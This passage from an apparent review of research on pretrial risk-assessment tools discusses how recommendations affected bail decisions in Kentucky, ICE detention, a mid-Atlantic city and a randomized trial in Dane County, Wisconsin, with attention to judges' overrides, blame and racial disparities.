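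The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, with an average difference of two points on the ten-point scale. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so a rise at the top of that range would mean an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chances.

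Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it while giving little weight to small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and did not use a cutoff to advance or reject anyone, so the officers had no recommendation to go against.

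## Kentucky bail: a recommendation added to a score judges already had

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law began recommending bail decisions to judges for defendants at two of the risk tool's three levels. The score was still calculated the same way, so Albright used the change to test whether a recommendation affects judges' decisions when it gives them no new prediction.

### What House Bill 463 changed

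Kentucky judges usually set bail over the phone. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the arrested person and fills in the risk checklist. At the time of the study, the checklist had 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, more than any other answer, and having no verified local address added 2. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer described the case to a judge, who decided in a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

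The judge's main choice is whether to require money for release. Albright calls a decision to require none "lenient bail". Some people pay money bail and are released, but Kentucky has no commercial bail bonds industry to put up the money for those who can't. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent the 83 days before his trial in jail.

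House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of growth in the state's jail and prison population. It recommended lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges who required money bail anyway had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent of all cases. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. Instead, it recommended lenient bail for scores below 14. The legislature was therefore asking judges to accept more risk rather than to predict it better.

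### Two predictions

Albright's model assumes that judges care only about their reputations and are blamed when a lenient decision goes wrong. If a judge requires money bail and the defendant pays it, then commits a crime or misses court, the judge's caution looks justified. Money bail harms the judge's reputation only when it keeps a person in jail.

Let p be the judge's believed chance of misconduct and c_II the cost to the judge of a lenient decision that goes wrong, as before. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and c_J the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge requires money when:

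p × c_II > q × c_J

Suppose q is 0.5, c_J is 1 and c_II is 3. The judge then requires money bail when they believe the risk is above 1/6, or about 0.17. If a recommendation shifts some of the blame to the legislature and cuts c_II to 2, the threshold rises to 0.25. If the judge believes a defendant's risk is 0.20, that defendant would face money bail before the law took effect and lenient bail afterward.

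The law recommended lenient bail whenever the risk level was low or moderate, and judges could already learn the level. If recommendations only give judges information, decisions should therefore stay the same. If they reduce the consequences for judges when a release goes wrong, lenient bail should become more common at the low and moderate levels and stay the same at the high level.

I think the first prediction is a little too strict. The levels rank defendants without giving a probability, so the law might have changed a judge's belief about how risky "moderate" defendants are, even though the score stayed the same. The judge might have reasoned that if lawmakers were willing to release these people, perhaps fewer of them fail than the judge had thought.

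### Lenient bail rose by half

Albright studied the first bail decision in each case between March 18, 2011, when Kentucky revised the checklist's weights, and June 30, 2013, just before it adopted the Public Safety Assessment. House Bill 463 changed much besides bail. It told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which could have changed who came before a judge, so Albright dropped those offenses from the data. About 131,000 cases remained according to the paper's text, although its main regression table lists 142,466.

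The first method is difference-in-differences, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them. Relative to this group, the rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50 percent from the starting rate of 31 percent.

Lenient bail became more common at every score the recommendation covered. Its rate rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60 percent among people with a score of 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from 18 percent among those with a score of 13.

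Decisions for high-risk defendants in Kentucky barely changed. Judges there apparently did not treat a missing recommendation for leniency as a reason to be harsher, though Virginia judges seem to have done so.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it has less than three months of data from before the law. The two groups showed no sign of diverging in that time, but it is a short period for establishing a trend.

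### Defendants on either side of the cutoff

The second method, like the cutoff comparison in Virginia, uses only defendants near a cutoff, in this case the one between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not.

Two other things change at the cutoff, so simply comparing the two defendants would mislead. The judge hears "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and the share with an earlier felony conviction jumps from about 40 to 60 percent. Both differences existed before the law too, so Albright measured the jump in lenient bail at the cutoff before and after the law and subtracted the earlier jump from the later one, a method known as difference-in-discontinuities.

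The table also includes the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Each figure is the rate at which judges granted lenient bail just below a line minus the rate just above it, in percentage points.

| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

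The difference of 6.2 percentage points at the upper line is the first estimate of the effect of the recommendation itself. Judges granted lenient bail to 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 points, so the difference is an increase of about 40 percent. In an earlier draft of the paper, the difference was 7.6 percentage points, or nearly 50 percent, and McKay's article also gives 50 percent for these marginal cases.

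### Judges who had not been using the levels

The law also required the officer and the judge to discuss the risk level, which they could leave out of their conversation before June 2011. This complicates the test because some judges may have received a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, which Albright was trying to avoid.

The jump at the lower line in the table gives an estimate of how often judges used the levels before the law. This jump, the effect of hearing "low" instead of "moderate", was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, so the earlier effect was about 80 percent as large. If every judge heard the level after the law, and those who newly heard it reacted like the others, then judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

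Albright then worked out how much of the 6.2 points the new use of labels could explain:

1. Before the law, the jump at the upper line was 6.5 points. It came from the label, in the 80 percent of cases where judges used it, and from the difference in felony records.
2. If felony records contributed nothing, the full effect of the label would be 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. If they contributed everything, it would be zero.
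3. The law brought the label into the remaining 20 percent of cases. This could have added at most 0.2 × 8.1, or about 1.6 points.
4. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

These limits treat the 80 percent as exact, but it is a ratio of two estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from each other. If judges had used the levels in only about half of cases before the law, the same calculation would put the lower limit at roughly zero. The estimates from before the law are also noisy because they come from so few weeks.

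Albright's other check avoids this arithmetic by looking only at people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk factors, about 7 percent of cases. A judge who heard that the charge was minor and the defendant had no record learned little from the label "low risk". The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

I find this the more convincing of the two checks, though it depends on an intuition about what judges already knew. A third of these defendants had been facing money bail. Hearing "low" might have corrected judges who had simply overestimated the risk, but the officer had just reported an empty record, which already gave them most of the reason to think the risk was low.

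### More lenient bail, few extra releases

Stevenson's 2018 article, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, had evaluated the same law. It measured the effect of the whole reform, including the duty to consider the score, over a longer period. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, close to Albright's estimate.

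The effect on releases was much smaller. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the pretrial release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points.

Part of the explanation must be that many people had been paying their bail. Before the law, only about 31 percent of these defendants got lenient bail, yet 63 percent were released, so roughly half of those facing money bail must have paid it. Lenient bail spared such people the payment but did not change whether they were released. Albright measures the judge's decision, so a 50 percent increase in lenient bail does not mean a 50 percent increase in release.

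Judges also kept overriding the recommendation. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70 percent and others for almost none.

The change did not last. Within a couple of years, the overall release rate fell below its level before the reform, and by the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial gain in release without money bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Virginia's tool similarly lost influence. But the later Kentucky figures are harder to interpret because the state replaced its checklist in July 2013, so judges were no longer responding to the same scores.

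### Black and white defendants

A March 2024 draft of Albright's paper includes an analysis by race that the April 2025 version leaves out. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to low- and moderate-risk defendants at about the same rate whether they were white (31.2 percent) or Black (29.8 percent). The law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants, opening a gap between people with identical scores and recommendations.

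If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a racial gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average and more of them were rated high risk. But that gap would have been 3.3 points across all defendants, and the actual gap was 9.3. Discretion therefore widened the racial disparity in Kentucky, whereas in most of the Virginia simulations full compliance raised Black defendants' relative incarceration.

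Most of the racial gap came from differences between judges. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the gap shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 percent. Judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher increased the use of lenient bail by about 4 percentage points less.

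Black defendants were more likely to come before a judge who ignored the recommendation for most people. The typical judge did not obviously follow it for white defendants and ignore it for Black ones. Stevenson had reached a similar conclusion about pretrial release. The result for defendants is the same as if each judge treated Black and white defendants differently, but training individual judges to treat people alike would do little to change it.

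Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to protect them less from political blame. The draft also mentions that these judges may simply have more experience or have seen more of the people they released fail.

### Blame, duty or convenience

Albright interprets the Kentucky results as evidence that recommendations reduce judges' liability, which here mainly means blame and its political consequences. After the law, a judge whose lenient decision went wrong could point to the legislature. This interpretation fits the data and matches the idea of a shield that some Virginia judges described.

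The Kentucky data record judges' decisions but not whether they feared blame, so the evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail killed six people, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

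A judge might also have followed the recommendation because it was the law. The section titled *Pretrial release and bail options* in the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) is worded more strongly than a recommendation. If a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order" release on a promise to appear or on an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. At moderate risk, the court "shall release" the person in the same way but must consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests.

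The section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes titled *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant* left the judge to decide how much risk a defendant posed. At first it did not mention the risk assessment, but an amendment that took effect in July 2012 told judges to consider it. A judge who disagreed with a "moderate" label could still find the defendant dangerous and stay within the law. But a judge who wanted to do what the legislature asked had a reason to be more lenient, even if nobody would ever assign blame.

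Convenience is another possible explanation. The law made lenient bail the default, and a judge had to say something extra to depart from it. That took only a few words on the phone, but even such a small burden may matter in a conversation that lasts a few minutes.

Judges faced a heavier burden in some drug cases. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), which took effect on the same day, required release without money bail for people whose drug charge could lead to presumptive probation, unless the court found them a flight risk or a danger. A court that refused had to explain its reasons in a written order. Albright's listed sample restrictions do not exclude these cases. If such cases were more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, as seems likely, this rule may explain part of the overall increase.

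The pattern across scores is weak evidence against the reduced-blame explanation. Suppose the recommendation cuts the blame for a failed release from 3 units to 2. The judge's expected blame then falls by 0.30 for a defendant with a 30 percent chance of failing, but by only 0.05 for one with a 5 percent chance. The effort of giving a reason, or the discomfort of departing from a statute, is the same in both cases. If reduced blame were the explanation, lenient bail should have increased less for the safest defendants, but it increased by at least as many percentage points for them as for people just below the cutoff.

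This hint is not decisive, because the size of the increase also depends on how many cases were close calls. Judges who had been requiring money from obviously safe defendants may have needed only slight encouragement to stop.

Albright argues that the liability theory predicts an increase at every score. A default or a legal duty would also produce that pattern. The fading of the effect does not show which explanation is right either. Reduced blame should have lasted, since a judge could always point to the legislature, but a legal duty should have lasted too. Judges may just have stopped paying attention once the law was no longer new.

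The Kentucky study therefore gives good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without a new prediction, but much weaker evidence that it does so by reducing blame. Blame, duty and convenience all belong to the objective channel, but whether the result would repeat elsewhere depends on which of them was responsible. For example, judges would not feel a legal duty to follow a software company's recommendation, and protection from blame would matter less to judges who don't face election.

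### Judges before an election

If blame affects judges' decisions, they should respond differently to a recommendation when more people are watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

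The change near elections is consistent with a temporary rise in how much a failed release could hurt the judge. It is hard to explain by beliefs about risk, because an approaching election does not make defendants more dangerous or change what the tool's advice means.

Whether the recommendation caused the change is less clear. Stevenson and Doleac's brief cites research showing that judges also impose harsher sentences as reelection approaches. A judge who becomes stricter in general will detain more high-risk defendants and so appear to follow the tool more closely. To show that the recommendation itself matters, researchers would need to compare defendants of similar risk, with and without a recommendation to detain, before and after the election.

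Pretrial misconduct changed little around the elections. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not help judges use predictions more effectively. Judges can evidently become more cautious when a recommendation protects them from blame, without making the public much safer.

The direction of the effect also depends on the advice. Kentucky's recommendation favored leniency, so protecting judges from blame would help defendants there. The recommendation in the election study favored detention, and a judge worried about voters had good reason to follow it. Stevenson and Doleac point to New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. The governor appoints judges there, and both governors in that period supported the reform. The reform also changed many other things, so this comparison is only suggestive.

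### When the immigration agency's tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change, removing a lenient recommendation. Its officers decide whether to detain or release noncitizens, using a tool that assesses flight risk and danger. The tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when the agency removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

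Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after that date. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often once it began recommending detention for nearly everyone. If they had been using it only as one source of information for their own judgments, they should have overridden it much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release.

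Hausman could not isolate the effect of a recommendation, as Albright's study tries to do, because ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. Some officers may have believed the new scores.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. This pattern would arise if officers were blamed for mistaken releases but not for mistaken detentions. It would also arise if officers simply preferred detention, since a strict officer will often disagree with advice to release and seldom with advice to detain.

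ICE officers also have much less independence than judges. A Kentucky judge who ignored the recommendation had to say a few words to a pretrial officer, while an ICE officer who ignored the tool could have the decision reversed by a supervisor. Hausman suggests that this hierarchy may have given the tool's advice extra weight. It also means that some of the fall in releases came from supervisors' decisions. ICE had decided to detain more people and changed its software to carry out that policy.

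## Bail overrides in a large US city: whether discretion adds information

Kentucky judges rejected most of the recommendations for lenient bail. Whether they were right depends on what they knew about the defendants that the checklist left out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a way to test whether overrides make bail decisions more accurate. The details below come from this working paper. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same headline results.

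The data cover 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, which the researchers do not name. The city was one of the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool.

### What the judges saw

For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of defendants, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins. The report also contained facts that don't affect the scores, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from a pretrial officer.

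Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant appearing by video from the jail. The private information in this study is therefore mostly written down and has little to do with how a defendant behaves in court.

The recommendation influenced the judges. Release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention. But judges still detained 12 percent of the people whom the tool recommended releasing (3,784 harsh overrides) and released 54 percent of those whom it recommended detaining (3,142 lenient overrides). Overall, judges released 83 percent of defendants, close to the 84.5 percent that the tool recommended, so the overrides mainly changed which people went free.

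As in the New York study, these figures record whether the defendant got out of jail, which is not always what the judge intended. In 82 percent of the lenient overrides, the judge had set money bail. Some of those judges may have expected the amount to keep the defendant in jail.

### Comparing at the same release rate

A judge may override a recommendation because they assess the defendant's risk differently or because they apply a different risk threshold for release. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by asking how many released defendants would have failed if the algorithm had released the same share of people as the judge.

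In an invented example, a court has 100 defendants in five groups of 20, with misconduct risks of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40 percent. The tool recommends releasing the four safest groups. If the court followed that advice, 10 of the 80 people released would commit misconduct, or 12.5 percent. Under a stricter rule that released only the three safest groups, 6 of 60 would, or 10 percent.

| Invented judge | People released | Failures | Judge's failure rate | Algorithm's rate for the same number released |
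|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| B | 60 | 7 | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| C | 80 | 8 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

Judge A overrides 20 recommendations but ranks people as well as the tool does, and is only stricter. Judge B has a lower failure rate than the tool's official advice would produce, but only because the judge is stricter. Releasing 60 people by score would have done better. Judge C releases as many people as the tool recommends and chooses them better, so this judge's discretion adds information.

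Judges in this city saw both the score and the recommendation, unlike those in the New York simulation, so the study compares using the tool to advise judges with using it to replace them. No judge in the data worked without the tool, so the results cannot show whether having it improved anyone's decisions.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

To find the algorithm's failure rate, the researchers needed to know what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose one judge had released every defendant the algorithm recommended releasing. The share of those defendants who failed would be the algorithm's failure rate at its official cutoff.

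Some judges came close to releasing everyone in this group of defendants. Judges in the city work in rotation, so people arrested at the same time and place come before a strict or a lenient judge largely by chance. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the failure rate among those released. They drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, which gave an estimated failure rate of 13.8 percent. They then did the same at other cutoffs.

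| Share of all defendants the algorithm releases | Estimated failure rate among them |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (official cutoff) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

If a court released people at random, 14.7 percent of them would fail, no matter how many it released. At its official cutoff, the algorithm improves on random selection by only about 1 percentage point.

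Unlike many studies of this kind, the method allows some judges to be better than others at ranking defendants, but it assumes that the line stays straight up to a release rate of 100 percent. If the lenient judges were also better at ranking defendants, the line would be too low at that point, because skill makes no difference once a judge releases everybody. Angelova and colleagues found better judges at all levels of leniency, which makes this less of a worry.

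The method also assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge ordered the release. That may be wrong if some judges attach conditions that help people stay out of trouble.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better.

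The 90 percent figure is a statistical estimate. In the raw data, 76 percent of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm. Some of the other judges probably had a lucky run of cases, and correcting for chance raises the share to 90 percent. The estimate ranges from 74 to 98 percent depending on the method, the definition of misconduct and the group of defendants.

The best-known estimate, that nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen people at random, is very uncertain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. The estimate is 92 percent with a slightly different way of drawing the line, and 20 percent if only missed court dates count as misconduct. Among defendants with felony charges, it is 14 percent.

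A rough calculation shows why this result is fragile. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 percent failed, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7 percent. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the people who stayed in jail would have failed had they been released. Yet they had on average about twice as many prior arrests as the people released. If the true figure for all defendants were 16.7 percent, near the top of the estimate's margin of error, about 21 percent of those in jail would have failed, and the judges as a group would have beaten random selection.

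Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would give the city a lower misconduct rate per person released than it had under the judges. The number of failures would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

The city's tool is a points checklist, so the gap between the judges and the algorithm does not depend on sophisticated technology. A machine-learning model with the same inputs lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

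### What sets the better judges apart

To compare judges, the researchers divided them into two groups. The "high-skill" group has 19 of the 62 judges, far more than 10 percent, because it includes everyone with more than a 10 percent estimated chance of outperforming the algorithm. Some of them probably do worse than the algorithm, but the group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's. The rate for the other 43 judges was 3.5 points above it.

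Luck explains part of this contrast, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared. But the differences seem to last. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after a correction for chance.

The skilled judges and the other judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts it uses. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts. The skilled judges' actual decisions led to 1.7 points less misconduct than their predicted decisions would have, and the other judges' led to 2.8 points more. Apparently the skilled judges were using something useful that the algorithm lacked, while the others were mostly adding noise.

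Some of the difference is visible in the written reports. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than skilled judges to release people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged with an aggravating factor, both of which predict misconduct. But adding such facts to the model explained almost none of the skilled judges' advantage, so what they were responding to remains largely unknown.

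The groups also differed in how they reacted to vivid events. Judges sometimes hear the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while on pretrial release. Over the four shifts after such a case, low-skill judges' release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points. The drop reached about 12 points in the second shift, according to a chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Skilled judges' release rates did not change, although the difference between the groups is only weakly significant. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

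Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a memorable case, which would lead judges to believe other defendants are more dangerous than they are. But such a case could also remind judges of what happens to a colleague whose decision goes wrong, and so make them more anxious to avoid a bad release even if their beliefs about defendants didn't change. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

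Low-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely than skilled judges to require money bail from defendants with the same score. Skilled judges more often ordered pretrial supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, these judges may have improved their defendants' behavior without being any better at predicting it. Money bail could worsen a judge's record, because who goes free then depends partly on who has money.

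In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much various factors mattered when they decided whether to require money bail. Skilled judges put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. The sample is small, but the answers fit the pattern in the court records.

A judge's experience, political party and legal training did not predict skill. Judges who had a career in the police were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with eight characteristics tested on 62 judges, one such result could be due to chance. A study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, which one of its authors describes in Inquest, found that former prosecutors and police officers were about 4 percent more likely to order detention. Comparing judges at equal release rates removes this difference in strictness.

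### Whether preventing misconduct is the only aim

In all of these results, a judge counts as better when fewer released defendants commit misconduct. Angelova and colleagues defend this standard on legal grounds. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so explicitly. They may not, for example, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt.

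Most judges also did worse than the algorithm when the researchers allowed for other aims judges may have. A judge who cares mainly about violence, for example, might tolerate more missed court dates, but 94 percent of judges did worse when only violent arrests counted. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent did worse.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were lenient toward the young. Such leniency would make a judge look unskilled in a comparison of all defendants, but it should matter much less in a comparison among young defendants only. Among defendants aged 25 or under, 84 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. In similar comparisons by race, education and seriousness of the charge, the share never fell below 74 percent.

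Concern about racial fairness does not seem to explain the poor results either. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between release rates for white and non-white defendants of equal risk. These judges were more likely to be in the high-skill group, so the fairer judges tended to be more accurate.

These checks are stronger than those in the New York study, but each divides defendants by a single recorded trait. None covers parenthood or employment, so a judge could still look unskilled for pursuing a related goal that the analysis leaves out, such as keeping a parent at home with children.

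Mercy still probably doesn't explain most of the gap. In more than half of the overrides, the judge was harsher than the tool, which had recommended release. The habits that distinguish the low-skill judges, such as detaining people from out of state or becoming stricter after an unrelated crime, also don't seem merciful.

### How judges describe their own overrides

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts about when they follow risk scores and when they override them. Their answers suggest that a single judge may override scores for several reasons.

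Some of those reasons concern the score's accuracy. One judge described a 62-year-old who was charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack cocaine and had a high score because of a long criminal record. The judge ignored the score, thinking it exaggerated the danger. Other judges worried that their tools penalized people for being unemployed or not finishing school.

The same judge was especially concerned about guns with high-capacity magazines, which the score did not take into account. Esthappan later watched this judge detain a defendant with such a weapon despite a low score. The judge may have thought that the weapon made a new crime more likely, which would raise p in the threshold formula. Or the judge may have accepted the low probability but thought that a new crime would be much worse, which would raise c_II. Esthappan found that many judges also relied on their own moral views of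 particular charges, which may have nothing to do with future risk.

One judge found the score most useful when there was no time to read the file, although this judge normally wanted to know what had produced a high score. Judges in a hurry may therefore follow the score in cases where they have not looked for a reason to override it.

Judges interviewed by Esthappan repeatedly raised the fear of publicity. Judges in one county said they did not want to see today's decision in tomorrow's newspaper. Another judge said of news reports about released defendants who hurt someone, "that could have been any of us". The interviews took place in other courts, but they support the possibility that vivid crimes make judges more afraid of blame.

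In the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected "detain" much more often than "release". If political risk were the main influence on judges, they would rarely override "detain". According to Esthappan, judges faced this risk if they released someone against the score and the person was arrested again, but not if they were harsher than the score. McLaughlin and Spiess also describe this imbalance in blame.

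Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively, mainly to justify punitive decisions. In one of the clearest examples, however, a judge admitted to citing the score to justify leniency when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the judge did not.

The interviews record only the reasons judges are willing to give, not how often each reason decides a case or whether the judges who gave good reasons also made good decisions.

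### Oversight when skill varies

If most judges make things worse by overriding the algorithm and a few make things better, making the algorithm's decision final for every judge would prevent the low-skill judges' errors but also discard the skilled judges' useful knowledge.

Replacing the low-skill judges' decisions would reduce misconduct far more than preserving the skilled judges' discretion, though. Low-skill judges handled 79 percent of the cases. If the algorithm decided only those cases, at the judges' existing release rates, misconduct would fall by about 2.7 percentage points overall, compared with 2.4 points if it decided every case. Letting the skilled judges keep their discretion therefore reduces misconduct by about 0.3 points, and probably less, since some of the judges classed as skilled were only lucky.

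A court would also struggle to work out which judges deserved the exemption. The average judge in the data released about 500 people over three and a half years. With so few cases, chance can easily move a judge's misconduct rate by 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to measure individual judges' performance reliably.

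They suggest learning from the skilled judges instead. Once someone identifies the information those judges use, designers could add it to the algorithm. Courts could tell judges to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail, and to disregard race. Courts could also give judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to fail. This feedback might backfire, because judges would hear about bad releases but never about needless detentions, and many already overreact to a single bad case. Reporting each judge's overall failure rate, next to the algorithm's rate for the same number of releases, would avoid that problem.

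No one has tested these ideas in this city. The case for limiting overrides also depends on how good the local tool and judges are. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk score, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge.

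## Dane County, Wisconsin: a trial of judges with and without the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw risk scores in a randomly chosen set of bail cases and decided the rest without them, whereas every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the scores. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, call this the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

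### What the judge received

The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-item checklist that does not use race or gender. It has six-point scales for the risk of missed court dates and of new crimes, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers seem to have estimated how much each factor multiplies the odds of failure and rounded the results to whole numbers of points.

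A local framework combined the three scores with other information, such as the type of charge, to recommend either a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail. A signature bond is a signed promise to return to court, with no money up front. Cash bail requires a deposit, and Wisconsin has no bail bond industry to provide it. The researchers treated the three cash bail levels as one recommendation.

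The clerk's office numbered cases as they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbering. The office calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

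The trial therefore tests the combined effect of everything on the printout, which gave judges a score, a recommendation and a convenient summary of the defendant's record. The results cannot show which of these mattered.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The results so far are interim and cover 1,891 people whose first hearing was in the first 12 months, about 40 percent of all cases.

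### The same number of signature bonds, for different people

The judge granted signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the printout and to 705 of the 948 in the group with it. Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

But the printout did change who got cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the printout raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The counts in a 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues show where the change came from.

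| Recommendation | Judge required cash bail, no printout | Judge required cash bail, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

With the printout, the judge was harsher toward people recommended for cash bail and more lenient toward everyone else. The two changes canceled out, so neither was visible in the overall rate of cash bail.

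This pattern may have arisen because the score changed the judge's estimates of risk, or because the judge was reluctant to depart from written advice. The trial did not record the judge's risk estimates, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations even with the printout. In 162 of these 232 overrides, the judge granted a signature bond instead of the recommended cash bail.

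The effect may have differed between men and women. Without the printout, 79 percent of women and 74 percent of men got a signature bond. With it, 84 percent of women and 72 percent of men did. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and the data included only 400 women. With the printout, the judge seemed more lenient toward women at every level of risk, so it may not have helped the judge tell safer women from riskier ones. The researchers found no clear difference by race.

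The PSA, like Virginia's score, adds points for youth. But in Dane County, people aged 22 or under got signature bonds slightly more often with the printout (77 percent) than without it (75 percent), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Errors that nobody can observe

To find out whether the judge's decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a new crime. The other is needless cash bail, imposed on someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond.

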